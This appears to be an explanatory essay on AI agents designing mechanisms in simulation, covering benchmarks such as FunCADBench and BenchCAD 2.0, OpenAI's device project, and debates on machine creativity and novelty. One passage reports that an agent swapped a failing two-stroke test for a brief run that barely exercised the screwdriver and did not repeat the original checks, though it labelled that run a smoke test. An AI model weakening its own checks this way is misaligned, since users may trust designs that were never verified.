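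In one run, an agent designed a wiper in which a continuously turning crank moves a set of bars that swing the blade back and forth. The wiper failed its first formal test because the crank kept reversing. The agent blamed the test's speed controller, which reacted too strongly to small errors, and asked for a much gentler one and an extra second of observation. The rules allow such requests as long as the required function stays the same, and the harness records them. In the next test, the wiper made four full sweeps (the task required three), returned to within a few thousandths of a degree of its starting angle (the task allowed one degree), and stayed together at the joints. It passed all five checks with no change to its shape, so the pass applies to a wiper with a gentle drive.

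### Machines from game blocks

An easier version of the problem gives the agent ready-made parts. *Compositional Machine Design as Program Synthesis with LLMs* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) studies this version using BesiegeField, a test environment based on the video game Besiege, in which players build machines from blocks. The agent receives a task in words and a library of parts that includes wheels, hinges, springs, cogs, propellers, containers and weights. The seven families of tasks are moving, throwing, delivering, jumping, lifting, flying and transmitting motion through gears. A simulation scores each machine, for example by how far it travels or throws a boulder.

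Models did substantially better when they described a machine by how its parts attach than when they used coordinates. The game's own files list the position and rotation of every block, and the game determines which blocks are connected by checking which ones touch, so a small error in one coordinate can make the machine fall apart. The researchers wrote a simpler language in which a design starts from one block and each command attaches a new part to a named face of an existing part.

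The researchers also compared ways of organising the work. In the simplest, one model wrote the whole machine in one go. In another, a designer proposed a machine and an inspector criticised its structure. After each simulation, a refiner proposed several edits, and the best one went forward. In the most elaborate, another agent first divided the machine into modules, which other agents built one after another.

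The stronger models tested, such as Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, sometimes produced working vehicles with powered wheels on a stable base, and launchers with a pivot and a counterweight. When they failed, it was usually because they assembled a reasonable plan incorrectly. For example, a wheel faced the wrong way, a part was attached to the wrong neighbour, or nothing supported the arm. Sometimes a model described a sensible mechanism and then wrote a program for a different one. Dividing the machine into modules helped when the overall plan was sound, but a weaker model could leave the later agents refining a mechanism that could not work.

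Simulation improved the designs, but a score alone helped less than a description of what had happened. This makes sense, because a low score for a throw could mean that the boulder left too early, the arm broke or the whole launcher fell over. In a separate experiment, the researchers trained Qwen2.5-14B, a fairly small open model, on the simulator's scores. After training, its best machine from the same number of tries was better.

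BesiegeField switches on every machine's motors by a fixed schedule, so the agent chooses only the structure. VLMgineer, a system by Gao and colleagues, also chooses the motion. Zhang and colleagues describe it as designing a tool for a robot arm together with the waypoints, the positions through which the arm moves the tool. Many tasks require this co-design, since a hook of the right length still misses the box if the arm lowers it on the near side. VLMgineer uses simulation to guide an evolutionary search. It selects among designs as the older methods do, but a vision-language model generates them.

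### Forty-six mechanisms

FunCADBench, from October 2026, provides no blocks, so the agent has to design every part, how the parts fit together, and how a person operates them. The 46 tasks range from a folding wall hook to an alarm clock, a bicycle and a machine that sorts and counts coins. Each request describes what the mechanism must do but leaves its construction open. For example, a two-digit counter has to advance by one each time someone pushes a rod, carry correctly from 09 to 10 and from 19 to 20, and keep its reading while the rod returns.

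Every task has a fixed list of behaviours to test. A testing agent adapts these tests to each design, and a program compares the measurements with the required values. The program also checks for overlapping parts ten times per second of motion, because a simplified simulation can let one solid pass through another. A design succeeds only if it passes every test and check.

Zhang and colleagues gave four models one attempt at each task, with up to three hours to work on it. Claude Fable 5.1 solved 32 tasks, GPT-6 Astra 22, Grok 4.6 19 and Kimi K3 14. In total, 34 tasks were solved by at least one model. These results are strong evidence of breadth, since the solved tasks include nail clippers, a scissor lift, a combination lock and a twin-cylinder engine linkage, and nobody adapted the models to any of them.

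The models differed mainly on the harder tasks. Each model solved eight or nine of the 11 simplest tasks. Fable solved 18 of the 20 medium-complexity tasks, while Kimi solved six. Of the 15 most complex tasks, Fable solved five, Astra one, and the other two models none. All four did worst on mechanisms that depend on contact between parts that engage, slide, lock and release.

No model solved the coin sorter or a music box with exchangeable tunes. More surprisingly, none solved the hinged toolbox, which only has to open against a stop and close again without losing its hinge pin. Astra solved the toolbox in a separate run, so the result of a single attempt at each task depends a good deal on chance.

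### A latch that didn't catch

A door's spring latch shows what a repair involves. When someone turns the handle, the latch has to draw back so the door can open. When they let go, a spring has to push the latch out again. As the door closes, the metal plate on the frame (the strike plate) has to press the latch's sloping nose inwards, and the latch then has to spring into the opening in the plate.

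In the test, the handle turns 70 degrees and the door opens about 23 degrees. The latch must protrude no more than 8 mm while the door opens and at least 10 mm after the release. The sequence runs twice without a reset, which takes 8.8 simulated seconds and includes 15 checks.

Grok's fourth revision passed 13 of the checks. The handle and spring worked, and the door opened and closed. But after both closings, the nose of the latch rested on the edge of the strike plate instead of entering the opening, so the door was shut but not latched. The feedback identified the two failed checks and gave the latch's depth in the opening as zero.

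Grok changed the long slope of the nose into a shorter ramp and added a shoulder behind it to catch the plate. The fifth revision passed all 15 functional tests, but the geometry check then showed that the latch and the faceplate overlapped slightly, which is impossible for real metal. In the sixth revision Grok cut away a little of the faceplate, and the design passed the functional tests and the geometry check. The test settings were the same throughout, so the improvement came entirely from the latch.

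Fable had a different problem with a gripper. The first version gripped a block, held it under load and released it, but the block then tipped off its rest, and the jaws closed on nothing the second time. The second grip measured 0 newtons, and the test required 10. Fable widened the pads and the rest and lowered the maximum input force from 50 to 35 newtons. The block then stayed within reach of the jaws, and the second grip measured 14.4 newtons. The first version would have passed a short test with a single grip.

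### How much the tests contribute

Zhang and colleagues repeated the experiment with Astra and Grok, varying the help that the agents received. The table shows how many of the 46 tasks the agents solved.

| What the designing agent had | GPT-6 Astra | Grok 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| The requirements only | 1 | 3 |
| The requirements and a simulator | 8 | 10 |
| Full tests, with only "pass" or "fail" as the result | 0 | 8 |
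| Full tests with diagnostics, but no images | 20 | 18 |
| Full tests with diagnostics | 22 | 19 |

An agent given only the requirements could write its own checks, but almost none of its machines passed the final evaluation. A simulator helped, and tests that covered every required behaviour and gave detailed results helped much more. So the general engineer in this experiment is the model plus a carefully built set of tests, and the tests account for most of Astra's score.

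The jump from 8 to 22 probably exaggerates the difference in quality. Agents with the full tests could revise their designs against the same list of behaviours that the final evaluation used. Designs from the first two rows were checked against that list only afterwards, when another agent had to prepare them for simulation. If this preparation was not finished, the design counted as unsolved, even though nobody had found a mechanical fault in it.

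When Astra learned only that a design had failed, it solved no tasks and usually gave up. In 43 of the 46 runs it handed in a partial result, typically with more than two of its three hours left, and it often explained that it had too little evidence to choose the next change. Grok mostly kept trying until its time ran out, and it solved eight tasks. On the door latch, it measured clearances and altered the hinges, the handle's bearings, the latch and the strike plate, but never found out which fault had caused the failure. This latch had a different design from the one it repaired with full diagnostics, so the two runs are only an illustration. They fit the pattern from BesiegeField, where models also needed to know both what had gone wrong and how badly.

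Removing images reduced the number of tasks solved only slightly, from 22 to 20 for Astra and from 19 to 18 for Grok. Even when the agents could look at pictures of their machines, they seldom did, and relied instead on the CAD program and the simulator's measurements. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a model's skill at producing impressive 3D scenes may be a poor guide to how well it reasons about mechanics.

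Records of earlier attempts made a larger difference. Grok solved 36 tasks, more than Fable, when it had up to eight attempts at each and could read what it had designed and tested before. No model had solved six of these tasks in a single attempt. Eight attempts without shared records solved only 24 tasks in total, so the extra attempts alone can't explain the result. The agent was building on its own failures, which is what supporters of the view mean by engineering.

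### The tests that nobody ran

The agents with a simulator but no fixed tests had to decide what to check, and they often did this well. For example, Astra noticed that an indexing table, which should turn in steps and stand still between them, was drifting during the pauses. It added a catch to hold the table and then tested the machine with disturbances and obstructions. But an agent that chooses its own tests can also omit an important one.

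Astra ran the alarm clock's escapement, the part that releases the gears one tooth at a time, for ten simulated minutes. It also tested the striker that sounds the alarm, and both parts worked on their own. It never tested the whole sequence of setting the alarm, sounding it and stopping it while the clock keeps time. In the finished design, the hour wheel ran into the alarm lever.

Grok's ratchet screwdriver had to drive a screw on the forward stroke without turning it back on the return stroke. When the 1.4-second simulation of two strokes under load broke down numerically, Grok repaired the test by replacing it with a 0.2-second run. The new simulation produced valid numbers, but the screwdriver's bit hardly moved, and Grok did not repeat the original checks. In another run, with the full tests, the screwdriver passed the checks of both strokes but failed both checks for the bit slipping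 backwards.

The agents disclosed these gaps. Astra's delivery listed the alarm sequence as unverified, and Grok labelled its short run a smoke test, an engineer's term for checking only that something runs at all. A user who sees a working escapement may therefore assume that the whole clock works, which is a greater risk than the agent misreporting its tests.

One weakness of the final evaluation is that GPT-6 Astra, one of the four competitors, configured the final tests for every design. A program gave the verdicts, but Astra decided which part was the handle, where the load went and how to measure the result. A mistake in these choices could fail a good machine or pass a bad one, and Astra might understand designs in its own style more easily. Fable led Astra by ten tasks, which makes simple favouritism unlikely. Still, results from a second examiner would be useful, particularly for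 the complex machines, where the ranking depends on a handful of tasks.

### Structure is easier than function

*LMBuild* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found a similar gap between looking right and working. It tested a much wider range of systems, 30 in all, from small open models to GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5. The 200 test objects included furniture, Lego models, mechanical assemblies and complete products such as a card shuffler and a 3D printer. The agent received an object's name and a picture. It could take parts from a pool or create new ones, and it had to specify the joints, materials and assembly order.

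The benchmark scores structure separately from function. Structure includes whether the parts connect and whether the object is stable. Function covers whether the object has the parts it needs, whether they move correctly and whether someone could operate it. Most of the leading commercial models had nearly perfect scores for structure, but every group of models had trouble with function. For example, a wheelchair can stand firmly on the floor and closely resemble the picture even though its wheels have no proper axles.

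The models did better on function when the request stated which working parts the object needed and how they should behave. So the agents failed partly because they hadn't worked out what a short request implies, though they could often build the right thing once someone spelled it out. *CADEngBench* (2026), another benchmark, reports that current models struggle with precise assembly and with edits that affect how a design functions.

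The stronger models in LMBuild also made better use of the freedom to create parts, while weaker ones relied on the pool of parts and sometimes struggled with the additional choice. This partly supports the view that general ability carries over to design. Liu and colleagues also found that models with stronger general reasoning tended to do better overall. But a few specialised systems performed comparably on particular measures, so training for one kind of object can partly make up for weaker reasoning.

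### A device from OpenAI

Benchmarks divide engineering into separate tasks, but a product needs a housing, electronics and software that fit together. OpenAI tried using GPT-6 Astra to develop a whole product, a small device that lets people talk to OpenAI's programming agent, Codex. According to the Spanish-language technology site Diario TI, OpenAI described the project on 3 November 2026 in a report called *Accelerating engineering for the physical world*. The model worked out the functional requirements, designed the housing and its internal supports, chose the electronic components, laid out the circuit board and wrote the firmware, the software that runs on the device.

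Two employees ran the project alongside their other work, and the design took less than a week. Innovation Post's *Dal disegno al pezzo* reports that they guided the successive versions and checked the results but did not edit the files themselves. An outside manufacturer then produced a small batch of prototypes in less than a month.

The first files were not ready for production. Astra had not consistently allowed for tolerances, the small deviations in size that manufacturing causes, or for what the manufacturer's machines could do. The files also lacked some details needed for assembly. The design went through several rounds of revision before it could be built. Infobae's *OpenAI logra que GPT-6 y Astra diseñen un dispositivo funcional* (2026) attributes these revisions to OpenAI's engineers, so the claim about unedited files may not apply to the files used for manufacture.

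The device is better evidence of range than any single benchmark score, because one model worked across industrial design, mechanics, electronics and programming, and the project produced real prototypes. But it is one project, which the company chose and described itself. The people who guided it could also notice problems and ask for changes, which is engineering work, though much easier than designing a device from nothing. Without a record of how often they stepped in, it is hard to estimate what Astra would have produced from the original request alone.

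OpenAI's other examples also closely involve specialists. Chip Ganassi Racing is testing a process in which an agent turns 3D scans of existing parts into editable CAD models and drawings, and the team's engineers check the dimensions and whether the parts can be made. At the car maker Mazda, a model varies the shape of a car's front and simulates the airflow, while engineers judge the results on style and cost. OpenAI also credits Astra and Codex with helping to create its Jalapeño chip, according to the newsletter The Rundown AI. OpenAI says its hardware teams used 23 times as many tokens (the units of text that models process) in October as in February. Diario TI points out that this figure measures how much the teams used the models, not whether they saved time or made better products.

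Hackaday's *Can AI Now Design PCBs That Just Work?* (2026) provides some outside evidence on electronics. It reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 69.3%, plus or minus 10 points, on EEBench, a test of hardware engineering by agents. Claude Opus 5 did about as well but was slower and cost more. EEBench's developers have a stake in the subject because they also make Atopile, a tool for designing circuit boards with code, and promote it for use by agents. Hackaday considers the results good enough for a quick prototype but notes that most boards need independent checks and strict testing before production.

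### Correct parts in the wrong places

BenchCAD 2.0 shows the remaining errors more clearly. The first version, described in *BenchCAD* (2026), is a collection of 17,900 CadQuery programs for industrial parts in 106 families. For the new version, the open research initiative BenchCAD planned to test agents that use tools, see the results of their programs and refine their work over several rounds.

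According to Innovation Post, the core of BenchCAD 2.0 is a set of 100 private tasks. Agents make parts from drawings with measurements, put assemblies together, reconstruct objects from 3D views and work out the connections on circuit boards. Software scores each answer between 0 and 1 by comparing the shape of the parts, their positions and the electrical connections with a reference. In the October 2026 results, GPT-6 Astra scored 0.59, Claude Opus 5.5 0.57 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 0.41, all at their highest reasoning settings. A task cost about 11 dollars on average with Astra and 28 dollars with Opus 5.5, and the median times were about one hour and nearly four hours, respectively.

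The typical error was to put the right part in the wrong place. Depending on the model, 83% to 96% of the part types that scored zero in the assemblies had the correct shape. In a rotating clamp with 36 jaws, Astra modelled two possible jaw positions and delivered the wrong one, so every jaw was off by 22 mm. An error like this may be hard to see in a picture of the whole clamp.

The models in BesiegeField had the same weakness when they chose a plausible wheel but attached it facing the wrong way. A part's shape depends only on its own measurements, while its position depends on everything it has to meet. Testing whether a design works would probably catch many of these errors, since a clamp with misplaced jaws is unlikely to hold anything. Comparing shapes can show only that the answer differs from the reference.

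On a circuit board with 101 components, Astra merged the 3.3-volt supply, the 5-volt supply, another supply line and the ground into a single connection, which would be a short circuit on a real board. BenchCAD reports that the models had not run specific checks for short circuits or missing connections. Such checks are routine in electronics. As with the alarm clock, the agent could probably have fixed the fault if it had looked for it.

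These scores may soon be out of date. In November, OpenAI announced that a newer internal model had scored 0.875 on BenchCAD 2.0, compared with 0.594 for Astra. Outsiders can't yet test the model. If the score is accurate, much of the trouble with positions and connections was a temporary weakness rather than a limit on what language models can do.

### Competence with familiar machines

There is now fairly good evidence that the best agents, when given thorough tests, can design working simulated versions of many everyday mechanisms and repair them when they fail. They are much less reliable with machines that combine several interacting functions, and they need a person or another system to make sure the tests cover the whole job.

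Almost all of this competence concerns machines that people already know how to build. LMBuild and BenchCAD 2.0 compare the agent's work with a known object or a reference solution, so on some of their measures an unusual answer can only lose points. FunCADBench is more open. Its indexing-table task requires turning a continuous rotation into four separate stops but does not prescribe a mechanism. Of the four models, only Fable solved it in a single attempt. But the benchmark checks only whether the table turns and stops as it should, so it does not measure whether the mechanism is new.

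## The view that machines only rearrange what people supplied

Sceptics can accept that agents design working latches and grippers but still doubt that this is invention, because in their view nearly everything in the result came from people. One argument is that training rewards a model for producing things that resemble its examples. Another is that people choose the problem, the parts and the measure of success before the machine begins, much as they define the space for an evolutionary search. The newest argument is based on experiments in which language models kept returning to a few familiar concepts. These arguments need separate answers because a model could, for example, go beyond its training data and still depend on people to tell it what is worth making.

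### Rewarded for likeness

A generative model learns from a collection of examples and produces new items of the same kind. In one common type, the generative adversarial network (GAN), one network produces designs and a second learns to distinguish them from the real examples. The first network improves by producing designs that the second classifies as real, so its training rewards only likeness to the examples.

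A design's resemblance to a working machine is a poor guide to whether it will work. *Beyond Statistical Similarity* (Regenwetter, Srivastava and colleagues, 2023) shows two bicycle frames that most similarity measures would rank as the closest pair among thousands. But one has a small gap where its parts should join, and under the same load, one frame bends more than a hundred times as much as the other.

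The researchers, from MIT and the MIT-IBM Watson AI Lab, trained three GANs on about 4000 valid frames based on real bicycles. Each frame consisted of 37 values and came with ten measures of performance, such as its weight and how far it bent under load. The first GAN learned only to match the collection. The second was also rewarded for performance and variety. The third also had to meet performance targets, and a classifier steered it away from frames that broke geometric rules.

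The first GAN matched the collection best but performed worst on every measure. According to MIT News' *To excel at engineering design, generative AI must learn to innovate*, it generated hundreds of realistic frames, none of them significantly better than existing ones and some heavier and weaker. The second produced lighter and stronger frames, but some had parts that overlapped or didn't fit. The third produced the best frames and broke the geometric rules much less often.

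Both GANs that accounted for performance produced frames less like those they were trained on. Regenwetter and colleagues measured this trade-off in a simpler test with two variables and two performance targets. A GAN trained only to resemble the examples scored 0.16 out of 1 for meeting the targets, while one trained for performance scored 0.43 but matched the examples less closely.

So the study supports the sceptics' diagnosis, but it also gives experimental evidence for the main reply, that feedback from physics can make a design differ from its sources. It's less clear how different the design can become. Every output was still a bicycle frame, and the researchers measured novelty by performance because they wanted the frames to keep resembling real ones. A lighter frame is therefore weak evidence of invention for anyone who thinks inventing means finding a new kind of machine.

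Language models first learn by predicting text that people wrote, which also rewards resemblance to existing examples. Later training can reward something else, as when the Besiege researchers trained a model on their simulator's scores. An agent also gets feedback from physical tests while it works, which clearly improves its designs. But the door latch that Grok repaired over six revisions remained an ordinary latch, and the agents in *RoboBuilder* seldom changed their basic concept. Better evidence that physical tests can lead to unfamiliar designs comes from searches that learn from no examples, such as the one that produced Thompson's circuit.

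### Who supplies the problem

In 1843 the English mathematician Ada Lovelace published notes on the Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer that Charles Babbage designed but never completed. She wrote that it had "no pretensions whatever to originate anything" and could do only what people knew how to order it to do. Alan Turing replied in 1950 that machines often took him by surprise. He also asked how anyone could be certain that their own original work hadn't simply grown from a seed planted by teaching.

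Taken literally, Lovelace's remark doesn't fit a system that searches. Thompson didn't know how to order a chip to tell two tones apart without a clock, but his search produced one that did. A sceptic can accept this and still point out that Thompson chose the task and decided what counted as success. NASA likewise told the antenna designers which frequencies, angles and dimensions it needed. If noticing that something is worth making is a large part of invention, then people did a large part of the inventing in both cases.

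In *Under What Conditions Can a Machine Be Called Genuinely Creative?*, Zeng (2026) develops this thought into ten requirements. The first seven describe a cycle in which a creative machine represents its surroundings, attends to part of them, finds what is wrong there, changes something, observes the consequences, updates its knowledge, and reconsiders what to attend to. The eighth requires that small steps of this kind can build up a larger structure. The last two are ethical and concern the values that guide the work and its effects on the people who live with the machine.

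The third requirement bears most on Lovelace's remark. According to Zeng, a machine that only responds to explicit instructions "remains primarily a tool for human creativity". An agent that repairs a winch until the winch lifts the box changes something, observes the result and learns from it, at least in simulation, but a person found the problem. The agent would come closer to meeting the requirements if it noticed that people kept hurting their backs and suggested delivering the boxes at waist height, so that nobody had to lift them.

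By this measure, current systems fall short in much the same ways. Zeng notes that programs for automated science generate hypotheses, run experiments and revise their work, but that people often supply the task, the setting and the criteria. Agents may also go through many rounds of planning, acting and observing while someone else decides what the task covers. Zeng treats the requirements as matters of degree and doesn't dismiss such systems as mere generators. In one of the paper's examples, software that divides a shape into four-sided elements for simulation treats any region it can't divide properly as a problem to solve. This is a very narrow kind of problem-finding, since people have already defined what a good division is.

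The framework is a definition with illustrations, and Zeng leaves its measurement to later work, so it can't show that machines aren't creative. It also sets a standard that many human inventors would fail. The contractor's engineers who designed the other antenna for NASA's satellites got their problem from NASA too, and nobody would say they designed nothing. The ethical requirements are odder still, because they imply that the inventor of an ingenious but harmful machine was less creative than the inventor of a harmless one. This seems to confuse whether a thing is original with whether it is good.

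A similar reply applies to the parts, since human engineers also recombine existing ones. The Wright brothers' first powered aeroplane drove its propellers with chains and sprockets, much like a bicycle. Regenwetter and colleagues imagine a model that is given a collection of only heavy mountain bikes and light road bikes, and produces a light mountain bike. They think this might be a useful innovation, even though it would look unrealistic compared with the data. This reply rests on examples and an appeal to consistency, not on measurements of how much human invention is recombination. It refutes the claim that rearranging old parts can never be inventive, but it doesn't show that machines choose their combinations as well as people do.

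Whether models can find varied problems is easier to test. Terwiesch, Meincke and colleagues (2026), in *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity*, reanalysed a contest about reusing materials, which had asked separately for unmet needs and for solutions to them. Software converts each idea into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, called an embedding. The similarity of two ideas with embeddings a and b is

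similarity(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

which is 1 when the lists point in the same direction and close to 0 when the ideas have little in common. The needs that people identified had an average similarity of 0.25. Those from GPT-4 ranged from 0.45 to 0.64, depending on the instructions. The samples were small, with 54 human ideas and 30 from the model, but the gap is wide. Using a model as an assistant may not help much either. *No Evidence for LLMs Being Useful in Problem Reframing* (2025) tested whether people restate design problems in more novel and useful ways with a language model's help, and its title gives the answer.

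### Familiar concepts

Design fixation is a designer's tendency to explore only a small part of what is possible because of earlier experience or assumptions. Chen, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Design Fixation in Generative AI*, apply the term to models. They had ten novice designers create office chairs with ChatGPT and an image generator, then compared the 96 resulting designs with 105 chairs from a design competition. They conclude that the models fixate too, though a study of ten novices and one kind of furniture can't show how common this is.

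Larger studies have compared the variety of ideas directly. *Do Large Language Models Produce Diverse Design Concepts?* (Ma, Grandi and colleagues, 2026) is the closest to engineering. The researchers gave GPT-4 five problems, including a device for folding towels, a new way to froth milk and a lightweight exercise device for travellers. For each problem, GPT-4 generated 800 solutions under 16 combinations of settings and prompts, and the researchers compared these with 100 solutions that online workers had written in 2019. The human solutions were more diverse on all five problems. But the workers weren't engineers, and such workers sometimes suggest impractical things, so some of their extra variety may have little value.

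Terwiesch and colleagues made a better-matched comparison. They took 200 ideas from a class of business students in 2021, before chatbots were common, and generated 200 with GPT-4 for the same assignment, a physical product for college students costing at most $50. The average similarity was 0.22 among the students' ideas and 0.41 among the model's. When the model was given six good examples first, its ideas were slightly more alike, at 0.43. Wording explains little of the gap between students and model, because at least 80% of it remained after a language model rewrote all 400 ideas.

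The models' ideas were less varied in every comparison, including those that used data from three earlier studies. The size of the gap, measured as Cohen's d (the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of the scores), ranged from 0.38, which is small, to 5.54, which is very large. The smallest gap came from a simple exercise in finding unusual uses for an object, and the largest from the contest about reusing materials. That is a bad sign for machine design, which, like the contest, is complicated and open-ended.

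Ideas can be similar and still be good. About 20 college-age Americans rated each product idea, and the model had produced 35 of the 40 that they were most willing to buy. They found its ideas only slightly less novel than the students' (about 36% against 41% on the rating scale). The students and the model produced the same number of ideas that were above the median for both novelty and willingness to buy. The less a student's idea resembled anything the model had suggested, the less people wanted to buy it. Many of the ideas that the model missed were therefore not worth much, although they might include a rare breakthrough.

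Human designers fixate too. *A Cognitive Framework for Idea Diversity in Large Language Models* (2026) reviews evidence that experts are especially prone to fixation because deep knowledge makes their thinking about a problem more rigid. It suggests that a model may do something similar within a single answer, since each new word depends on the words already written. This evidence gives the reply some support, but only as a comparison between individuals. A group of people has more varied fixations than a thousand copies of a model, which all have much the same one.

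### Attempts to widen the variety

The strongest reply is that the narrowness depends on how people use the models. Terwiesch and colleagues tried several remedies, most of them with GPT-4o, a model from 2024. In the table, diversity is 1 minus the average similarity, so higher is better.

| Source of the ideas | Diversity |
|---|---|
| Students | 0.773 |
| A pool of four companies' models | 0.763 |
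| GPT-4o, with a random persona for each session | 0.757 |
| GPT-4o, solving problems that students had identified | 0.739 |
| GPT-4o, with a random design constraint for each session | 0.735 |
| GPT-4o, revising short drafts to make them more varied | 0.698 |
| GPT-4o, ordinary request | 0.679 |
| Existing ideas that the model made "bolder" twice | 0.575 |
| GPT-4o, one idea per session | 0.452 |

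The pool did about as well as the students, with no statistically significant difference. Random personas, such as a nursing student who works night shifts, came close. They did slightly better than problems picked by students, which weakens the claim that variety has to come from people who notice needs. Random constraints, such as the study's requirement that the product fold flat to fit in an envelope, would suit an engineering agent particularly well. A user could easily run the same physical goal many times with different constraints.

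Some obvious remedies for the lack of variety made it worse. Asking the model to make its ideas bolder led it to add scents to many of them. Starting a fresh session for each idea produced the least variety. People asking a design agent separately for machines would be using it in roughly this way, so many customers with similar requests might get nearly the same design.

GPT-4o's ideas came closer to the students' ideas as it generated more of them, but only slowly. The average distance from a student's idea to the nearest one from GPT-4o fell from 0.546 with 100 ideas to 0.478 with 1000. For the student idea that was hardest to match, the distance fell only from 0.762 to 0.711.

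*IDEAFix* (Carichon, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) tested prompts more systematically, with 81 design tasks, 25 prompts and five models. Many of the prompts followed methods that human designers use to escape fixation, such as TRIZ, a set of inventive principles. All of these methods increased novelty, measured as distance from the ideas that plain prompts produced. Short instructions to go beyond the obvious and include wild ideas generally worked better than elaborate methods. But models from different companies still produced very similar ideas, heavily biased towards digital technology.

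That finding need not conflict with the success of the pool, because the two studies made different comparisons. Terwiesch and colleagues compared the variety within a pool with the variety among students, while Carichon and colleagues looked at how closely the models resembled one another. Models that resemble one another may still, when pooled, match the variety of a class of students who also have a lot in common.

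There is good evidence that prompting and pooling can widen the variety of short written ideas. The models in these studies are old and their results differed greatly, so the exact gaps probably don't hold for current systems. The newest model that Terwiesch and colleagues tested is from February 2025. There is much less evidence for working machines. Zhang and colleagues compared the variety of catapults designed by models and by people in BesiegeField, but left this out of their main results because models still struggled to produce even one good machine reliably. Now that agents can design dozens of working mechanisms in simulation, someone could give one agent the same physical goal a hundred times and count the different machines that pass. This would require a rule for deciding when two machines are different.

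## What counts as a new design

Deciding whether an agent's machine is new requires both a rule for telling machines apart and a decision about what a new machine has to differ from. People in this debate make that second decision in different ways, often without saying so, and can therefore agree about every part of a robot but disagree about whether it is new. Lipson means that a search can reach designs nobody had imagined, while Terwiesch and colleagues measure how much a set of ideas varies. In a table comparing earlier work, *RoboBuilder* credits a system with "new mechanisms" if its designs go beyond tuning parameters.

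### New to whom

The cognitive scientist Margaret Boden distinguished two kinds of new idea. An idea is P-creative (P for psychological) if it is new to the person who has it, and H-creative (H for historical) if nobody has had it before. In *creativity in a nutshell*, she imagines a twelve-year-old girl who has never read *Macbeth* and compares the healing power of sleep with someone knitting up a ravelled sleeve. Shakespeare had the idea first, but it is still her own unless the adults talking to her had already supplied its main parts.

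That exception is hard to apply to language models because they were trained on many patents and engineering textbooks. When an agent draws a winch with a ratchet, it is hard to tell whether the agent worked out the design or recalled it. Thompson's evolutionary search had no such sources, so every circuit it found was new to it.

We can judge whether a design is new in history only from the record of earlier designs, which is never complete. A factory may have used a mechanism for years and kept it secret. Calling a design new therefore always means that no earlier example is known.

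Boden also requires a creative idea to be valuable, since random scrap metal may well have a shape that nobody has seen before. Peckham, Hicks and Goudswaard (2024), in *Are generative design tools creative?*, likewise require novelty and appropriateness, but they judge the process instead of the product. Otherwise, they argue, a glacier might count as creative for carving a valley. They checked 15 design tools, some of them methods that people apply by hand, for four phases: analysing the problem, generating ideas, evaluating them and putting one into practice. None of the tools, which date from 2023 or earlier, could identify a problem for itself. Judging the process is a reasonable standard for creativity, but it doesn't determine whether a design is new, because the valley carved by the glacier is new too.

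### Combining, exploring and transforming

Boden (2009), in *Computer Models of Creativity*, distinguishes three forms of creativity and thinks AI can model them all. Combinational creativity joins familiar ideas in an unfamiliar way, as with the light mountain bike that Regenwetter and colleagues imagined. This can take judgement, because an apt analogy depends on noticing that two things share a structure and assessing how strong the likeness is (*Creativity and artificial intelligence*). Exploratory creativity searches a space of ideas that has its own rules and finds possibilities nobody had noticed. Transformational creativity changes those rules. *Can computer models help us to understand human creativity?* (National Humanities Center, 2010) describes the deepest cases as those in which someone has an idea that their earlier way of thinking made impossible.

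In the design of NASA's ST5 antenna, the program explored the space of four-armed antennas, and the engineers transformed that space when they changed the encoding to a single arm.

Whether a design explores a space or transforms it depends on how someone describes the space. A CAD program can represent almost any rigid part, so an agent that writes CAD programs hardly ever leaves the space of designs they can represent. But if the space is "winches with drums", replacing the drum with two cords that get shorter as a motor twists them together would count as a transformation, although the machine is the same under either description. One can also treat a change of rules as a step through a larger space of possible rules, which turns every transformation into an exploration. Boden's three forms are therefore better for describing how somebody reached a design than for deciding whether it is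 new.

### Concepts beyond what is known

The French design researchers Armand Hatchuel and Benoit Weil developed concept-knowledge theory, which puts newness at the centre of design. In this theory, knowledge consists of statements that the designer can call true or false, and a concept is a description that the designer can't yet settle with that knowledge. "A winch without a drum" may be a concept. "A winch with a 3 cm drum that lifts this box" is not much of one, because the designer can settle it with a short calculation.

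The designer develops a concept by adding properties to it. Some properties, such as a hand crank, are already found in known winches and only narrow the description. Others, such as having no drum, extend the idea of a winch beyond every winch the designer knows. Each addition also raises questions, such as what shortens the cord if nothing winds it. The designer may then learn that two cords shorten when twisted together, which suggests the next property. The process succeeds when the concept becomes knowledge, meaning that the designer knows how to make the thing described.

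Kazakçı (2014), in *Conceptive Artificial Intelligence*, uses the theory to explain how design differs from the tasks that most AI methods were built for. In a decision, the options X already exist, and the task is to evaluate them with some function f:

X, f → Y

In machine learning, the objects X and their labels Y already exist, and the task is to find the function that connects them:

X, Y → f

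In design, X is empty at the start. Kazakçı gives the example of human-powered flight. Leonardo da Vinci had the concept but lacked the knowledge to make it real. Centuries later, engineers from MIT and NASA built a working aircraft, the Daedalus.

Kazakçı classifies genetic algorithms, a common kind of evolutionary algorithm, as machines that construct things but don't form concepts. The algorithm that produced Thompson's circuit fits this description, since Thompson supplied the idea of a tone detector without a clock. Language-model agents are harder to classify, because they can write down "a winch without a drum" and then look for a way to make one.

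Applying the theory strictly requires knowing what the designer knows. Researchers can question a human engineer, but a language model has no list of beliefs, and its answers may change with the wording of the question. The standard also depends on the designer. Some roboticists already use twisted cords as actuators, so the winch without a drum would extend one engineer's knowledge but be routine for another.

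### Matching human results

John Koza, a computer scientist who developed genetic programming, a kind of evolutionary search that breeds computer programs, chose a more practical standard. In the late 1990s he and his colleagues drew up eight criteria for calling an automated result "human-competitive". Meeting any one is enough:

1. Somebody patented the result in the past, or it improves on a patented invention, or it would qualify for a patent today.
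2. It equals or beats a result that a peer-reviewed journal accepted as new.
3. It equals or beats a result in an archive that a recognised panel of experts maintains.
4. It deserves publication as a new scientific result, regardless of the fact that a machine produced it.
5. It equals or beats the latest human solution to a long-standing problem that people have solved better and better.
6. It equals or beats something that counted as an achievement in its field when people first discovered it.
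7. It solves a problem of indisputable difficulty.
8. It wins or holds its own in a regulated competition against people or programs that people wrote.

An annual competition has used these criteria since 2004, and the ST5 antenna won a gold award in the first year.

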